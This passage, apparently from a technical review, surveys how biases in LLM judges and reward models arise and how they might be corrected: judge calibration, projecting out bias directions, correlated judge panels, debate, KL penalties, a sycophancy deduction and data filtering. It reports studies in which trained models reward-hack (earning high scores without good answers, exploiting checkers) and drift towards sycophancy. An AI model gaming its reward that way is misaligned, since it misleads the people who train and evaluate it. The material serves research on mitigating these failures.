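Without human labels, a developer can still compare judges with one another. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers and turned each judge's verdicts into chess-style ratings. A small neural network then adjusted how much each comparison counted, based on how similar the two answers were to each other and to the answer the judge would have written. The network learned to pull every judge's ratings towards the average of all ten.

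On 100 new prompts, the correction reduced the typical spread between judges from 194 rating points to 71 and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But simply averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so a developer who can run all ten would do better to average them.

The trial also shows why agreement between judges is a poor target. When the team removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed more closely, with the spread falling further to 66 points, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

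With a reward model, a developer can intervene inside the network. Fein and colleagues began with pairs of correct answers, one short and one padded. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, before computing a score. The average difference between the padded and short answers gives a direction, p, that roughly stands for length. With p scaled to length one, the correction removes that component:

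corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

The reward model then computes its score from what is left. This worked for length, hedging and, in three of the five reward models, the order of options. On RewardBench 2, the length correction reduced the correlation between answer length and the DeBERTa model's score from 0.61 to 0.07. It also worked for newer reward models that preferred short answers.

Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When reward models chose the best of 64 answers to maths problems, the length correction raised accuracy slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The strength of the corrections still needs tuning, because removing too much can do harm. In a test of stated confidence, removing half of the relevant component left one Skywork model's calibration unchanged, but removing all of it cut the correlation between confidence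 and correctness from 0.35 to 0.13.

The method failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing other damage. In these reward models, agreement with the user seems to lie along the same direction as useful information about quality. The team didn't train a policy on the corrected scores, so the effect on a full training run is unknown.

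### Panels of judges

If one judge is biased, an obvious response is to ask several. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of k judges makes errors with variance V, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then

V × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With independent errors, ρ is zero and nine judges cut the variance to a ninth. Otherwise the panel is only as good as a smaller number of independent judges, namely

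k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ and no further judge helps.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ for nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, with the majority answer of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones and limits any larger panel with the same correlation to about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a developer needs labelled examples to know which judge is best. More complex ways of weighting the votes recovered at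 most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

Stronger models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a group of six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. On a harder safety dataset, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

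These correlations cover all errors, including those made because a question is hard. For a preference such as one for bullet points, the reward gaps are more directly relevant. A panel that averages its judges' scores has the average of their gaps. Gaps of +0.2 and −0.2 in two judges therefore cancel, but if every judge has a gap of +0.2, the panel's gap stays at +0.2 however many such judges the developer adds. For example, the length scores of Soumik's five judges had different signs and average +0.18, while their markdown scores were all positive and average +0.53.

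A majority vote can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose nine judges each prefer the bulleted answer 55% of the time when two answers are equally good, and their remaining errors are independent. The majority then picks the bulleted answer 62% of the time, and the reward gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5, because voting reduces the random error that had partly hidden the shared preference. Developers who want a panel for training should therefore average scores rather than count votes, and choose judges whose measured biases differ in direction.

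Letting judges debate each other can make their verdicts less consistent. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup in which one model judged two answers, a second criticised the verdict, and the first could revise it over three rounds. The researchers made changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the answers or stating that most people preferred one, and counted how often the final verdict stayed the same. When DeepSeek-V3 debated itself, swapping the order left 82% of verdicts unchanged without debate and 72% after one round. Consistency fell for all four biases they tested, and further rounds did not restore it.

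Ma and colleagues interpret this as amplified bias. Some of it may be noise, because they encouraged the critic to disagree, and a judge that changes its mind at random also becomes less consistent. When one model read several independent verdicts and then decided, the results stayed within about 2% of a single judge's. Debating a critic modified to ignore the order of the answers raised GPT-4o mini's consistency when the answers were swapped to 83%, compared with 79% alone and 65% when it debated an ordinary copy of itself. Adding the modified model's verdict to the independent verdicts made little difference, because the deciding model gave it no special weight.

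### Penalties during training

A stronger KL penalty lowers the optimisation strength, a, and so reduces the product ab that determines how far a favoured feature spreads. It also weakens everything else the model learns from the judge. If bullet points earn 0.2 extra points and a better explanation earns 1, halving a from 5 to 2.5 reduces the growth in the odds of bullet points from a factor of 2.7 to 1.6, and the growth in the odds of the better explanation from a factor of 148 to 12.

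Trials have given mixed results on whether the trade is worthwhile. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a Llama model against a judge built on Qwen3 14B, with five KL penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the trained models showed similar reward hacking at every weight, meaning they earned high scores without giving good answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a KL penalty worked "decently well" on smaller models. Gradient regularisation, which favours policies whose scores change little when their parameters change slightly, usually worked better. Its advantage was largest with weak reward models.

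The penalty can also do harm when the base policy is worse than the policy that training would reach. In one test in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of training with imperfect checkers, raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

A deduction aimed at one feature avoids much of this cost. Shapira and colleagues ask for the smallest change to training that stops agreement with false beliefs from rising above its level in the base policy. In the notation of the covariance formula, ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Deducting λ points from every agreeing answer multiplies those odds by a further e^(−aλ). The two effects cancel when

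λ = (1/a) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes agreement rarer and no deduction is needed. When quality is independent of agreement, m₁/m₀ equals e^(ab), so λ equals the reward gap b.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that meet the condition, this deduction gives the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy. With the deduction, the agreement rate on each prompt exactly equals the base policy's rate. The deduction is the same for every agreeing answer, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities, and the model can still learn to prefer the better ones.

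The guarantee doesn't reduce sycophancy that the base policy already has, and the right deduction, λ, varies with the prompt and the optimisation strength. In the earlier example where a few correcting answers score very high, λ is 0.83 at strength 1 and zero at strength 3. A single deduction for all prompts is more practical, but it keeps only the average rate steady.

Above all, the developer must know which prompts contain a false belief and be able to detect agreement reliably. Many answers agree only by implication, and a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues didn't run a training trial. They credit Papadatos and Freedman with showing in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

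### Changing the training data

Reference data limit drift in the retraining loop, but they also dilute the improvements the judge selects for. Choosing preference pairs carefully, as in the length control of the Meta-Rewarding experiment, can limit drift while diluting those improvements less.

A harder case is a feature that really does accompany better answers. Hahm and colleagues tried three specialised reward models on their keyword "AI", which appeared in 19% of answers before training. The table shows the highest keyword rate and win rate each reached in PPO training. A win rate of 50% means no improvement on the starting model.

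| Reward model | How it is meant to resist bias | Keyword rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | Averages the parameters of several reward models | Nearly 100% | Over 90% |
| RRM | Adds training pairs that help separate relevant content from irrelevant features | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | Limits how much information about an answer the score can use | 59% | 64% |

WARM, RRM and InfoRM all still gave higher scores to answers containing the keyword. WARM probably failed because averaging removes the quirks of individual reward models, but these models had all learned the same association from the same pairs. RRM and InfoRM slowed the keyword's spread, but the answers also improved much less. Under best-of-n, the three methods performed almost identically, and both the keyword's frequency and the win rate rose as n grew.

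Hahm and colleagues also refitted the reward model over five rounds, adding new comparisons of the latest policy's answers each time and restarting the policy from the original model. The keyword spread as before in the second and third rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, the latest policies used it in nearly every answer, so most of the new pairs had it on both sides and no longer trained the reward model to prefer it. But the win rate also rose more slowly in the fifth round.

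In the earlier results, an unbiased reward model didn't stop the keyword either, but removing the keyword's link with quality did. A developer could break such a link by adding the feature to some answers or removing it from others without changing their quality. Both this method and filtering, which OpenAI used for its creature words, require knowing the feature in advance.

Hahm and colleagues tested an automatic method for finding such features. It looks for prompts whose answers fall into two distinct groups with different scores. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the manipulated model and only 2 for an ordinary one, but the team reports a false positive rate of 56%, which is too high for routine filtering.

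### Answers that a program can check

A program that compares a final answer with the known solution is not affected by headings or a confident tone, so using one removes the most common judge biases. No such check exists for most advice and essays.

The check can still accept wrong answers. *Wrong the Same Way* finds that learning shared across prompts can either suppress or amplify the tricks that get such answers accepted. In one series of tests, the share of exploits ranged from 5% to 100% and accuracy from 93% to zero. Developers often also reward correct formatting, which can introduce another bias. In the maths experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a policy trained without regularisation concentrated too much on the formatting reward and solved fewer problems.

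Even a perfect check doesn't constrain the parts of an answer it doesn't test, so one format can still displace the others, as happened in the *Echo Chamber* experiments.

### What the economic models predict

A quota is the simplest way to help a kind of answer that a judge undervalues. In Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, a quota equalises outcomes but leaves workers with less reason to become qualified. A quota in training could similarly weaken the pressure to improve the undervalued kind of answer, depending on which answers it lets through.

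The judge with a level bias in the earlier example passes 70% of good and 20% of bad answers of kind B, or 45% overall, compared with 65% for kind A. Raising B's scores until the judge passes 90% of good and 40% of bad answers makes the overall rates equal and keeps the 50-point difference between good and bad answers from which the model learns. If the developer instead reaches 65% by accepting rejected B answers at random, the pass rates become 81% and 49%. The difference shrinks to 32 points, so the model improves more slowly at B. The deduction proposed by Shapira and colleagues resembles the safer option of raising scores, because it shifts all the answers in a group equally and preserves their order.

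The economic models also predict that a correction can come too late. In the toy model of bias and practice, removing the bias after round 20 had little effect. To bring method A's share back down, a developer would need an opposite bias that outweighs A's advantage from practice. At round 10, the opposite bias would have to be more than one and a half times as large as the original, and at round 20 about five times as large. It would also have to reward answers that are worse for the time being.

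None of these trials tests either prediction. The researchers didn't set a minimum share for a neglected kind of answer and then measure its quality, or correct a judge partway through training to see whether lost skills returned. The closest evidence on late correction comes from Wolf and colleagues, who found lasting damage even when reward models were refitted, but they attribute it to a loss of variety, not to skills that had diverged. A direct test would start several copies of a model with the same biased judge, correct the judge after 5 rounds for some copies and 20 for others, and use problems with known solutions to track how well each copy performs with each method.
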